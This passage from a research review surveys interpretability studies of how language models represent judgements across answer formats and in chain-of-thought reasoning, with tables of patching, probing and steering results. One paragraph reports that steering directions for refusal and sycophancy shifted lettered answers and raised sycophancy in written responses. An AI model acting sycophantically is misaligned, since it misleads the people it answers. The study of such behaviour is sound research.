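The evidence that judgement itself collapses comes from a different intervention, in which the researchers replaced the shared edges one after another with their values from the counterfactual prompt, which contains an item with the opposite answer. This pushes the rating towards the opposite answer by design, so the damage to judgement isn't directly comparable to the damage to factual knowledge.

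Removing only the three shared heads of Gemma-3-12B had a more specific effect. Accuracy on the clinical questions fell from 79% to 63%, while removing three random heads made no difference. Accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 78.0% on claims and from 60.3% to 60.0% on fact completions. The small drop on claims is evidence against these heads being a general evaluator of content, which should also matter for deciding whether a claim is true. They may be more important when the model has to choose among several possible answers.

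### Copying a judgement from one format into the other

Overlap shows that two formats use the same components, but these components could still represent the judgement differently in each format. To test this, Feldhus and colleagues saved the shared components' activations on a rating prompt where the model gave a high rating. They then copied them into a verdict prompt about an item that the model judged negatively. If the components represent the judgement in the same form, the verdict should change to "Yes" or "Entailment".

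The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. An asterisk marks results from at most 26 pairs. The researchers report no result for Llama on STS-B.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| MNLI | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| STS-B | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Yelp | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
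| RewardBench | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

In Qwen2.5-7B, at least 99% of verdicts changed on MNLI, STS-B and RewardBench. The model never answered "5", so the later components must have converted the copied activations into a word that suits the new format, as the shared-core hypothesis predicts. A useful control would copy activations from a prompt that the model rates 1. If they also produced "Yes", the effect would not depend on the judgement.

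In the other four models, the transfer usually failed. The researchers attribute this to the output stage, which they think responds only to certain activation patterns and becomes more selective in larger models. MNLI has three possible labels, and they suggest that the copied signal spreads over all three, so none stands out. In Gemma-3-27B, they converted the output-stage activations into vocabulary tokens to see which answers the activations favoured. The strongest MNLI label was about 2.7 times as strong as the weakest, compared with about 19 times on STS-B.

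The results don't fit this explanation well. If the signal had spread over three labels, "Entailment" should have gained some probability, but in Gemma-3-27B it stayed at 8.0% after the transfer. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded with the same three labels, and Gemma-3-27B also failed on CoLA, which has only two.

The researchers concede another possibility, that the evaluator's activation pattern is itself format-specific. They consider this less likely, partly because a judgement can be moved between tasks. To move it, they averaged the activation differences between good and bad items on one task and added the resulting vector to the activations on another. A vector from CoLA raised the average rating on MNLI to between 4.2 and 5.0 in all five models. However, both prompts asked for a rating, so this shows that the judgement has a similar form across tasks but doesn't test whether it does across formats.

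A vector constructed from verdict prompts didn't work when added to rating prompts for the same task. The table shows the average rating on STS-B before steering and with each kind of vector.

| Model | Before steering | Vector from CoLA ratings | Vector from STS-B verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.86 | 4.95 | 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.94 | 4.98 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.71 | 4.66 | 3.70 |
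| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.04 | 4.97 | 3.47 |

The output stage was the same in the last two columns, and it responded strongly to a vector from rating prompts, even though that vector came from a different task. The verdict vector therefore seems to lack something that the rating vector has. The researchers again attribute the failure to the output stage, but they write that the failure in a related control "reflects a missing steerable direction". This evidence favours a format-specific evaluator, although the verdict vector could also have been too weak.

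Copying whole activation patterns from verdict prompts into rating prompts had little effect either. The average rating rose in most cases, but in 22 of 24 model-task combinations, the most probable rating reached 4 or 5 for fewer than 7% of items. On CoLA, Qwen2.5-7B gave lower ratings after receiving activations from a positive verdict (1.65 instead of 2.29), although the transfer in the other direction had worked for every item.

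Copying activations between two verdict prompts would help decide between the explanations. If this changed the verdict in cases where copying from a rating prompt had not, the output stage would be working, and the two formats would have to represent the judgement differently. So far, only Qwen2.5-7B provides strong evidence for a common representation, and only in one direction. The other models share components between formats, but it is doubtful that those components represent the judgement in the same form.

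### Medical cases answered with a letter or in free text

Ratings and verdicts are both single tokens. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) compared lettered answers with free text. They gave Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B 60 descriptions of medical cases and asked how urgently the patient needed care. The four levels of urgency were stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and go to the emergency department. The lettered prompt added 50–60 tokens of options and instructions after the same case description. Two other language models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels.

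The direction of the format effect depended on the model. When the patients described their symptoms in everyday language, free-text answers were 16.7 percentage points more accurate than letter answers in Gemma 3 4B, but 10.0 points less accurate in the 12B model and 6.7 points less accurate in Qwen, where the difference was not statistically significant. A researcher who tested only the 4B model could conclude that answering with letters hides medical knowledge, while one who tested only the 12B model could conclude that it helps the model use that knowledge.

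In the 4B model, most of the effect came from one arrangement of the options. In the 14 cases it got right only in free text, it picked "B" (see a doctor within weeks) when the right answer was "C" (within 24–48 hours). Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried all 23 other ways of assigning the letters to the four levels of care. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to an average of 69.8%, close to the 71.7% in free text. The model tended to pick the same level of care when the letters changed, so it didn't simply prefer the letter "B". Reassigning the letters made little difference in the other two models.

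#### Urgency in the case and at the last token

The format effect may arise because the options change how the model represents the case, or because they change only how it turns that representation into an answer. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers trained linear probes on sparse-autoencoder features from a late layer to detect whether a case was an emergency. The table gives the probes' AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

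| Model | Case text, letters | Case text, free text | Last token, letters | Last token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The options come after the case and can't influence activations within it, so the close match in the case text is not evidence for a shared core. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that their medical features, unlike random ones, are most active within the case text. This shows that the features respond to medical content, but it doesn't show whether both formats use them in the same way.

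If a prompt states the format before the case, the format could affect how the model reads the case. The researchers ran such prompts on Gemma 3 4B, but only to test whether a probe could predict from the last token which cases the model would answer correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. With the format instructions first, the probe's predictions improved for one change of format and got worse for another.

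The drop at the last token doesn't explain the format effect either, because it is about as large in free text as with letters. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy fell to chance in both formats, although the model still answered most cases correctly. The probe must therefore be missing information that the model uses. This may be because Qwen's sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct about 34% of the activation, or because later attention heads can still attend to the case.

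#### Features of the option block

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also calculated how much each feature at the last token directly raises or lowers the logits of the four letters. For feature f and letter ℓ, this is

$$\text{contribution}(f,\ell) = a_f \; d_f^{\top} u_\ell$$

where a is the feature's activation, d the direction it adds to the residual stream and u the direction that raises the letter's logit. They ignored the signs and added up the contributions. Features that are most active in the option block accounted for 93.2% of the total in Gemma 3 4B and 91.9% in the 12B model. The three medical features they had selected in each model contributed nothing.

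These percentages are less informative than they look. If one feature adds 1 to the logits of all four letters, it contributes 4 to the total without affecting the choice, while a feature that adds 1 to "D" alone contributes 1. Features that make the model answer with a letter, whichever one it is, can therefore dominate the total. The decision also has to take the form of a letter at this point, and the letters occur only in the option block, so even a feature that represents "the right answer is D" would probably be most active there. And with 16,384 features in total, there could be many medical features besides these three.

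A second method gave similar results for Gemma 3 12B. A natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into verbal descriptions, described the activations in the case text as mainly medical in both formats. At the last token of the lettered prompt, it described all 60 activations as mainly about the options, with medical content second. The researchers report no description for the last token of the free-text prompt, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the letters.

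These findings are correlational because they come from reading activations, not changing them. In Gemma 3 4B, removing the features associated with the format difference or steering along that difference changed at most 2 of the 60 lettered answers. The researchers plan to patch activations at the last token, which would be a more direct test.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Internal representation, not clinical knowledge*. The revised version makes a weaker claim, which is about as strong as the evidence supports. It places the strongest correlates of the format effect near the point where the model selects its answer, and leaves open whether the formats also differ in clinical representations that the researchers didn't measure.

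### Computing a sum and checking one

A verdict can also require a different computation from the start. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters check simple sums. The prompts contained a short word problem with a worked solution, such as "5+8=13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", and the model had to call the solution valid or invalid. Each solution had an error in either the sum or the final answer, while the counterfactual prompt had no error. The researchers used attribution patching to search for circuits, and included only prompts that the model had classified correctly.

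Fewer than 0.1% of edges were enough to reproduce the verdicts almost completely. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, most edges in the circuit for errors in the final answer were in the middle layers at the position of that answer, and a smaller number were in higher layers at the last token. The middle layers contained what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which compare the number in the sum with the number in the final answer. The researchers could control the model's verdict by patching a few of these heads.

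A model that relies on this comparison can detect that 13 and 16 differ without computing 5 plus 8. It would therefore accept "5+8=16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", in which the wrong number occurs twice. The models compute sums mostly in higher layers than the ones where they check them, so the format here changes more than the output stage.

The choice of counterfactual prompts probably made this contrast look sharper. In each pair, the two numbers disagree in one prompt and agree in the other, so attribution patching gives high scores to components that compare them. A different pair could keep 13 in both places and change the sum from 5+8 to 5+7. The two numbers would then match in both prompts, so if the model detected the error at all, it would need a component that computes the sum.

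The researchers also added activations from higher layers to the residual stream in lower layers, a test that doesn't depend on how they found the circuits. The models then became much better at detecting errors, which suggests that the information was already in the network but arrived too late for the check. The shared-core hypothesis therefore seems wrong for this pair of formats in small models. A verdict prompt like "The sum of 13 and 25 is 38. True or false?" contains only one candidate for the sum, so a model has no second candidate to compare it with and might handle the prompt differently.

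### Steering directions that follow the letter

If a model answers multiple-choice prompts through an output stage that works with letters, a method that looks for the components or directions behind an answer might find those that represent the letter rather than the content of the option. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by changing the options' letters but not their content.

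The researchers used NormBank, a dataset of social norms in which the right answer depends on the situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. The prompts asked whether a behaviour was A (taboo), B (normal) or C (expected). To get a steering direction from "taboo" to "expected", they averaged the difference between the model's activations on expected and taboo cases at the last prompt token. Adding this direction to the residual stream made the model more likely to answer "C".

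The direction could therefore represent either "expected" or "C". To find out which, Gao and colleagues kept the direction fixed and changed the letters in the test prompts. If A now stands for "expected", a direction that represents the meaning should favour "A", and one that represents the letter should still favour "C".

The table gives the effect in four models, averaged over three such directions. Each number is the increase in the log-probability of the target relative to the starting point, after subtracting the effect of random directions. The "letter" column uses the letters from the original prompts, and the "meaning" column uses whichever letters now have the original meanings.

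| A / B / C in the test prompt | Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The original letters could not reveal the problem, because the result would be the same whether the direction followed the letter or the meaning. With every other assignment, the direction followed the letter more than the meaning. This also held when the researchers used only pairs of cases that the models had classified correctly under all six assignments.

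They then also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the original letter or its counterpart (Z or 3 for C) more than the option's place in the list, but it was much weaker with the new labels. In Mistral-7B, for example, it fell from 4.68 to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and to 0.32 with numbers. So the direction depends more on the particular letters than on a general idea of "third option". The exception in this larger test was Qwen2.5-7B, in which the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

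#### Where the letter takes over

Halfway through the models, the directions followed the meaning slightly more than the letter, but from 62.5% of the depth onward they followed the letter more on average, most clearly at 75%. This is consistent with a format-specific output stage, though the layer at which the change occurred differed between models.

Gao and colleagues also found that the letter effect almost disappeared (0.004 instead of 0.218 on a probability scale) when they took the direction from the end of the case description, before the model had read the options. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports more generally that useful steering directions depend on what a model is about to do as well as on what the text already contains.

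The researchers used gradients to identify the dimensions of the residual stream that most affect the choice between letters. The part of the steering direction in these dimensions made up 15.4% of its squared length but retained 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remaining 84.6% retained 1.0% of it. Removing the part in these dimensions did not make the direction follow the meaning any better.

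Results on other datasets were mixed. On MNLI, the directions followed the letter in three models and the meaning in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels people's actions as bad, ok or good, the directions followed the meaning under all five new assignments. The researchers take this as evidence that the outcome depends on the task. But they used earlier layers for this dataset in three of the four models (for example, layer 16 instead of 23 in Llama-3.1-8B). Depth mattered a lot on NormBank, so the choice of layer could explain some or all of the difference.

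A last experiment compared lettered answers with free text. Gao and colleagues applied published steering directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to two Llama 2 models and had three language models score the written responses from 0 to 10. The hallucination direction worked in both formats. The refusal direction strongly affected the choice between A and B but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy direction slightly lowered the lettered measure but raised the score for written responses by 1.11 points. Someone selecting directions by their effect on lettered answers would have kept the refusal direction and discarded the sycophancy direction.

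## Components found when the model reasons in writing first

A cloze prompt, a lettered question and a verdict each require a single prediction, so a localization study can look for the responsible components in one run of the model. With chain-of-thought, the model runs again for every token it writes, and each token is added to the input for the next run. Asked for the sum of 13 and 25, it might write: "3 plus 5 is 8. 10 plus 20 is 30. 30 plus 8 is 38. The answer is 38." The model did the calculation earlier, at several positions, and can copy the last 38 from the text it has already written.

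### Which prediction to patch

The probability that the model gives answer a to question q depends on the steps c that it writes in between:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_c p(c \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, c)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes these steps, which is a product of one probability per token. The second is the probability that it then gives this answer. Patching experiments often use one saved text for c so that positions correspond between the two runs. With c fixed, patching at the last token before the answer tests only the second factor. Components that influence what the model writes affect the first factor.

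The table shows three possible patching experiments on the running example. In each, the text stops just before the token the model has to predict, and the patch is at that position.

| Text ends in | Change in the counterfactual text | Tokens compared | Components the patch can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 plus 5 is" | 25 becomes 24 in the question, and 5 becomes 4 in the step | 8 and 7 | Those that add 3 and 5 |
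| "The answer is" | The result of the last step becomes 37 | 38 and 37 | Those that copy the written result |
| "The answer is" | 25 becomes 24 in the question, and the steps stay the same | 38 and 37 | Those that work out the sum from the question |

In the first experiment, the text contains no 8 to copy, so the model has to add. "3 plus 5 is" is in effect a cloze prompt inside the written reasoning, so one would expect to find the late MLP layers that matter in direct arithmetic. In the second, a model that copies will answer 37 on the counterfactual text, and restoring the output of a head that attends to the written 38 brings back the right answer. The model added 3 and 5 at an earlier token, so a patch at this position can't detect the addition. In the third, a model that only copies answers 38 both times, so there is nothing to restore. The output shifts towards 37 only if the model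 also derives the sum from the question.

A counterfactual text that changes the question and all the steps consistently would combine the last two experiments and could not distinguish copying from recalculation.

The result also depends on whether the model continues writing after the patch. Suppose a patch at "3 plus 5 is" changes the prediction from 8 to 7. If the experimenter keeps the saved text, the next token is still 8, the later steps build on it, and the final answer probably stays 38. If the model continues on its own, 7 enters the text and the answer may become 37. The same component could therefore change the final answer in one experiment and have almost no effect on it in the other.

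### Several sources for one answer

In *How to think step-by-step*, an early attempt to trace such pathways, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 7B logic puzzles about invented creatures. In one puzzle, all tumpuses are bright, every lempus is a tumpus and Max is a lempus, and the question is whether Max is bright. Because the creatures don't exist, the model can't rely on memorized facts, which should reduce the role of the MLP layers. The prompt also contained solved examples, and the model wrote out the chain from "Max is a lempus" to "Max is bright".

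The researchers divided this text into ten subtasks. Five involved deciding what to write next, three involved copying a statement from the question, and two involved drawing a conclusion of the form "A is B, B is C, so A is C". They found that the sets of heads for these three kinds of subtask overlapped considerably, although they had expected a separate circuit for each kind.

The heads differed more by depth. In the first half of the model, heads moved information between related creatures. After "numpuses are rompuses", for example, the activation at "rompus" also carried information about "numpus". The activations in these layers at first reflected word associations from training and gradually came to reflect the puzzle. The heads that wrote the answer token were all in the 16th layer or later, about halfway through the model.

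Several of these heads wrote the answer at the same time, and they took it from different places: the solved examples, the question and the steps the model had already written. Dutta and colleagues looked for these pathways without switching any heads off, because other heads often compensate for a missing one. The model used its own steps more in some subtasks than in others.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes the pathways as a direct attempt to solve the problem from the question, alongside the step-by-step procedure. But a head that takes a word from the question isn't necessarily part of a shortcut. To write "Tumpuses are bright" as a step, the model has to copy that statement from the question. Evidence for a shortcut would have to show that the model can reach the conclusion without the intermediate steps.

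### Copying the stated answer

If the final answer can come from several places, one can make them conflict and see which one the model follows. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, did this without looking inside the models. The models received a grade-school maths problem from the GSM8K dataset with a finished solution, and had to give the answer. Garcia varied whether the steps were right and whether the closing statement ("The answer is 24") was right. The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer.

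| Steps | Stated answer | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Garcia concludes that the stated answer matters far more than the steps. The first two rows support this, but the last two show that the steps also matter. When the stated answer was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40% in the smaller model. This effect is hard to see when the stated answer is right, because accuracy is close to 100% anyway. For the same reason, a patching study that uses only ordinary solutions, in which the steps and the stated answer agree, could miss the components that use the steps.

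#### Which steps seem to matter

To find out which steps a model depends on, researchers often corrupt part of a written solution and measure how much accuracy falls. Garcia corrupted the first, middle or final third by changing numbers and swapping operations such as plus and minus. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B with and without the answer statement.

| Solution | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Final third corrupted |
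|---|---|---|---|---|
| With answer statement | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 21.0% |
| Without answer statement | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |

Removing the statement shrinks the effect of corrupting the final third from 76 percentage points to 4 and makes the middle third the most important, even though the calculations in the solution are the same in both rows. The first row alone would suggest that the model uses only the final third.

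The pattern was reversed on 60 synthetic problems whose solutions define the relevant quantities at the beginning and never restate the answer at the end. In Phi-3-mini, corrupting the first third cut accuracy from 80.0% to 3.3%, while corrupting the final third cut it only to 70.0%. These problems also differ from GSM8K in other ways, so the comparison within GSM8K is better evidence that the answer statement is responsible.

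The answer statement is hard to remove without also lowering accuracy. In some tests, Garcia replaced it with a sentence that contained no answer. When that sentence was "Let me verify this computation", Qwen 2.5-7B gave the answer with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases. With a more neutral sentence, the model solved 27.3% of the problems, far below the 60.6% it reached with the answer statement. Garcia therefore also looked at the 76 problems that this model solved in both versions. On these, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by 97.4 points with the statement and by 10.5 points without it.

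Larger models followed a wrong statement less often. The rate was 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B, 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. Size may not explain the whole difference, because the two larger models were tested on an earlier set of problems in which the wrong statement was less forceful. Qwen 2.5-32B could also solve 30% of its problems without any solution text, compared with 5% for the 7B model.

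In most of these results, the models read solutions instead of writing them. When Garcia examined models that wrote their own solutions, fewer than 5% of answers were settled early, so the models may well calculate as they write and copy only at the end. Patching at the final answer with a saved text is similar to having the model read a solution, and in small models it would probably find components that copy. Garcia's experiments can't identify these components. The components might resemble the name movers in GPT-2 Small or the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla, which also find an earlier token and raise its logit.

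Garcia recommends that corruption studies measure how well the model does with the question alone, record where the text states the answer, and test every part of the text. These checks would be useful for patching too.

### Hard problems depend more on the steps

One way to avoid the answer statement is to cut the text off before it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly in several written steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue from there. They counted a wrong final answer as error propagation.

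The experiments used GSM8K, the MMLU exam questions and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows each model's accuracy before any corruption, followed by the rate of error propagation.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
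| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

In Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on datasets that were harder for the model. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the written reasoning of a larger reasoning model, was much less likely to follow a wrong step. Jia and Mu attribute this to the model's tendency to check its own work.

Besides differing in difficulty, the datasets require different answer formats (a number for GSM8K, a letter for MMLU), and the researchers corrupted them differently. They changed numbers and operations on GSM8K, but on the other two datasets they inserted false claims, some of which named a wrong option as the answer. Copying an inserted answer could therefore explain part of the error propagation on MMLU.

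Two further comparisons suggest that difficulty matters independently. In Gemma, only 6.5% of errors spread when Jia and Mu inserted similar false claims into GSM8K solutions, using a wrong number instead of a wrong letter, compared with 64.5% when they changed numbers in the harder arithmetic problems of BBH. Within MMLU, where the answer format and the types of corruption stayed the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts".

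The figure for BBH is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found error propagation in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. Their rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the datasets stayed the same. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so it means difficulty for that particular model.

On an easy sum such as 13 plus 25, patching at a middle step may correctly identify the components that add 3 and 5, even though the final answer doesn't depend on them. If that step is damaged, the model can still compute 38 another way. On harder problems, the answer is more likely to depend on such components.

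Jia and Mu also tried to find this difference inside Gemma. A probe predicted with 86.2% accuracy, from the activations around the corrupted step, whether the error would spread. Always predicting that it would not spread would be right in roughly 72% of all cases. But adding the probe's direction to the residual stream never changed the outcome reliably. Adding eight directions at the highest strength changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the error had spread. The probe therefore detects something related to the outcome, but most of what causes the outcome must lie elsewhere or take a different form.

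#### Deleting a step

A step can also look unimportant because another step contains the same information. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini but only 1.4% of the time for Kimi-K2.5.

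Kimi still needed to reason in writing: it solved 96% of the problems with written steps and 2% without them. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that its individual steps are interchangeable, much like components that back each other up. Deleting single sentences can therefore show that a step is necessary, but a model can score low on this test and still depend on its written reasoning.

### Heads that choose the next step

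Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, patched at the middle steps of the reasoning. They gave four models, with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, a list of facts and rules, along with solved examples in a compact notation. Each step selects one or more known facts, then a rule, and then states the new fact that follows.

Nguyen and colleagues first looked for tokens that the models gave a probability below 0.8. Most of these occurred where the model had to choose a fact, decide whether to add a second fact, or choose a rule. Once the models had chosen the rule, they were usually confident about the new fact. The researchers then localized these three choices, so their circuits mainly explain how a model picks its next step and explain less about how it carries that step out.

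For each choice, they made a counterfactual prompt that required a different token. For instance, to study the choice of a fact, they changed one of the given facts so that the model had to use another. They restored the clean output of one head at a time, either at the changed words or at the token just before the choice.

These two positions produced different lists of heads. The heads found at the changed words were mostly in earlier layers and are called reading heads. Those found just before the choice were in later layers and are called decision heads. When Llama-3.1-8B chose a rule, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right token by more than 30 percentage points. In the Qwen models, the largest effect was above 12 points.

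Setting to zero the most important heads for all three choices (about 3% of all heads) reduced the accuracy of individual steps to nearly zero in all four models. Removing a random 3% had far less effect. The final answers alone would have understated the damage. After the targeted removal, Phi-4 still answered 44.6% of questions correctly on a test with two possible answers and 29.2% on one with three, roughly what guessing would achieve. It also kept to the required notation while its reasoning was wrong, so at least some of the components that maintain the format must be separate from those that choose the steps.

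The heads also seem to matter for formats other than written deduction. Removing the heads for just one kind of choice hurt performance on MMLU about as much as removing random heads, but removing the heads for all kinds of choice together hurt it substantially more than removing the same number of random heads. The loss on MMLU was still smaller than the loss on the deduction tests.

These results agree with those of Dutta and colleagues in two respects. Some heads take part in several kinds of choice, and the main decision heads of Llama-3.1-8B are in the second half of the model. But both studies focused on attention heads, and Nguyen and colleagues left out MLP layers. A study of written arithmetic that also left them out would miss the layers that probably produce the 8 in "3 plus 5 is 8".

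### Comparing runs with and without written steps

Another approach is to compare a model's internals when it reasons in writing and when it answers directly. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, tried this with sparse-autoencoder features in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They presented GSM8K problems either alone or after three examples solved with written steps.

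Chen and colleagues took the activations from layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so what they call chain-of-thought is the effect of reading worked examples. They copied features from the run with examples into the run without them. This significantly raised the log-probability of the right answer in the 2.8B model but had no reliable effect in the 70M model. The useful information was spread widely, and copying only the features that differed most between the prompts did not capture all of it.

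The examples may have helped for reasons other than their reasoning steps, since they also show the model that a number should follow. A better comparison would use examples with answers but no steps. The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so a feature in one need not correspond to the feature with the same index in the other. Swapping features is only meaningful if both activations go through the same autoencoder.

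#### Removing heads selected by patching

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short word problems from the SVAMP dataset. Both prompts contained one solved example, but only the example in the reasoning prompt included steps.

Dura and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning and saved the output of every head at every token. They then copied one head's output at a time into the direct-answer run, at the position where the answer begins. No single head had a meaningful effect. So they grouped the tokens of the reasoning by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all of them together.

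They ranked the heads by two measures. The first was how similar the model's output became to its output after written reasoning. The second, margin recovery, is the usual patching effect, but with the logit difference taken between the right answer and the highest-scoring other token. Patching the chosen heads together moved the direct run towards the reasoning run on both measures. Activations from reasoning on a different problem helped less, and random activations did not help.

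The researchers set these heads to zero at every token to test whether the model needs them. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 32. Where there are two numbers, the first is for heads chosen by similarity and the second for heads chosen by margin recovery.

| Heads removed | Written reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Random heads | 12 | 5 | 11 |
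| Chosen with activations from the same problem | 0, 2 | 4, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Chosen with activations from another problem | 3, 2 | 2, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Chosen with random activations | 4, 9 | 2, 4 | 6, 2 |

With written reasoning, removing the heads in the third row lowered accuracy from 65.63% to 0.00%, while removing random heads lowered it to 37.50%. This shows that the heads in the third row matter more than typical heads, but not that they are specific to reasoning, because heads chosen with random activations were nearly as important. When heads were chosen by similarity, removing them left 0 of 32 answers correct with real activations and 4 with random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger when heads were chosen by margin recovery, with 2 and 9 correct answers respectively. Dura and colleagues point out that random activations may pick out heads that are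 sensitive to any disturbance. Real activations may also pick out such heads.

The chosen heads also mattered for bare equations such as "14 + 312 =", where the model did not write any steps. Removing them cut the number of correct answers from 11 to 3, while removing random heads made no difference. The chosen heads seem to have a role in arithmetic or in producing numbers generally. When the model answered word problems directly, removing them had about the same effect as removing random heads.

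After removal, the model sometimes garbled numbers, used material from the solved example or failed to reach the phrase "The answer is". The drop to zero therefore includes failures in the output stage. The patching method takes a head's output from the middle of the reasoning and inserts it where the answer begins, for example from "3 plus 5 is" to "The answer is". If this helps, the output contains something useful for the answer, but the test doesn't show what the head did at its original position. The study used one very small model and 32 problems, so it is better evidence that written reasoning relies on many heads together than evidence for a particular circuit.

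### Heads that appear after reasoning training

Many recent models are trained further to reason at length before they answer. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) searched for circuits before and after such training, mainly in Qwen models, and called a head "emergent" if it appeared only in the circuit found after training.

The kind of training affected how many new heads appeared and how long they lasted. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to imitate written solutions, many new heads appeared, about half of them within the first 100 training steps, and most remained until the end. A form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers produced fewer new heads, which appeared and disappeared as the reward changed. In a small Llama model, imitation also added many heads, but in different layers.

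The choice of prompts makes these lists hard to interpret. For a model with reasoning training, Park and colleagues put the opening of its own answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", in the clean prompt and the original model's opening in the counterfactual prompt. For the original model, they swapped the two. The circuits before and after training therefore come from opposite comparisons, and the two openings differ partly in style. A head could count as emergent because it responds to "Okay, so", even if it doesn't help solve the problem.

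Removing the heads is a better test of their importance, but the results were mixed. The table shows percent accuracy on two years of AIME, a difficult maths competition, and on the somewhat easier AMC. Both models were trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The last row shows accuracy after removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions.

| Heads removed | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
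|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only before training | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, the emergent heads mattered somewhat, but the trivia heads were indispensable. In the larger one, removing any of the three groups raised the AIME 2024 score. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is a single problem. The evidence was stronger for the heads that appeared when Park and colleagues trained their own model to imitate solutions. Removing about ten of those heads lowered scores on every test, often to nearly zero.

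The most direct comparison of formats used Qwen3-8B, in which the user can switch written reasoning on or off. The circuits found in the two modes largely overlapped. The researchers found many heads that occurred only with reasoning off, but none that occurred only with it on. They interpret the additional heads as compensating for the missing steps. Removing some of these heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 36.6% but lowered the AMC score from 67.4% to 61.4%, so it is unclear whether they help or hinder.

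With reasoning switched on, the same model scored 80.0% on AIME 2024. If the circuits are roughly right, the heads that are active when the model answers directly could produce this large improvement without additional heads, because they run again for every written token and can use the results of earlier steps.

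## Whether different components mean a different mechanism

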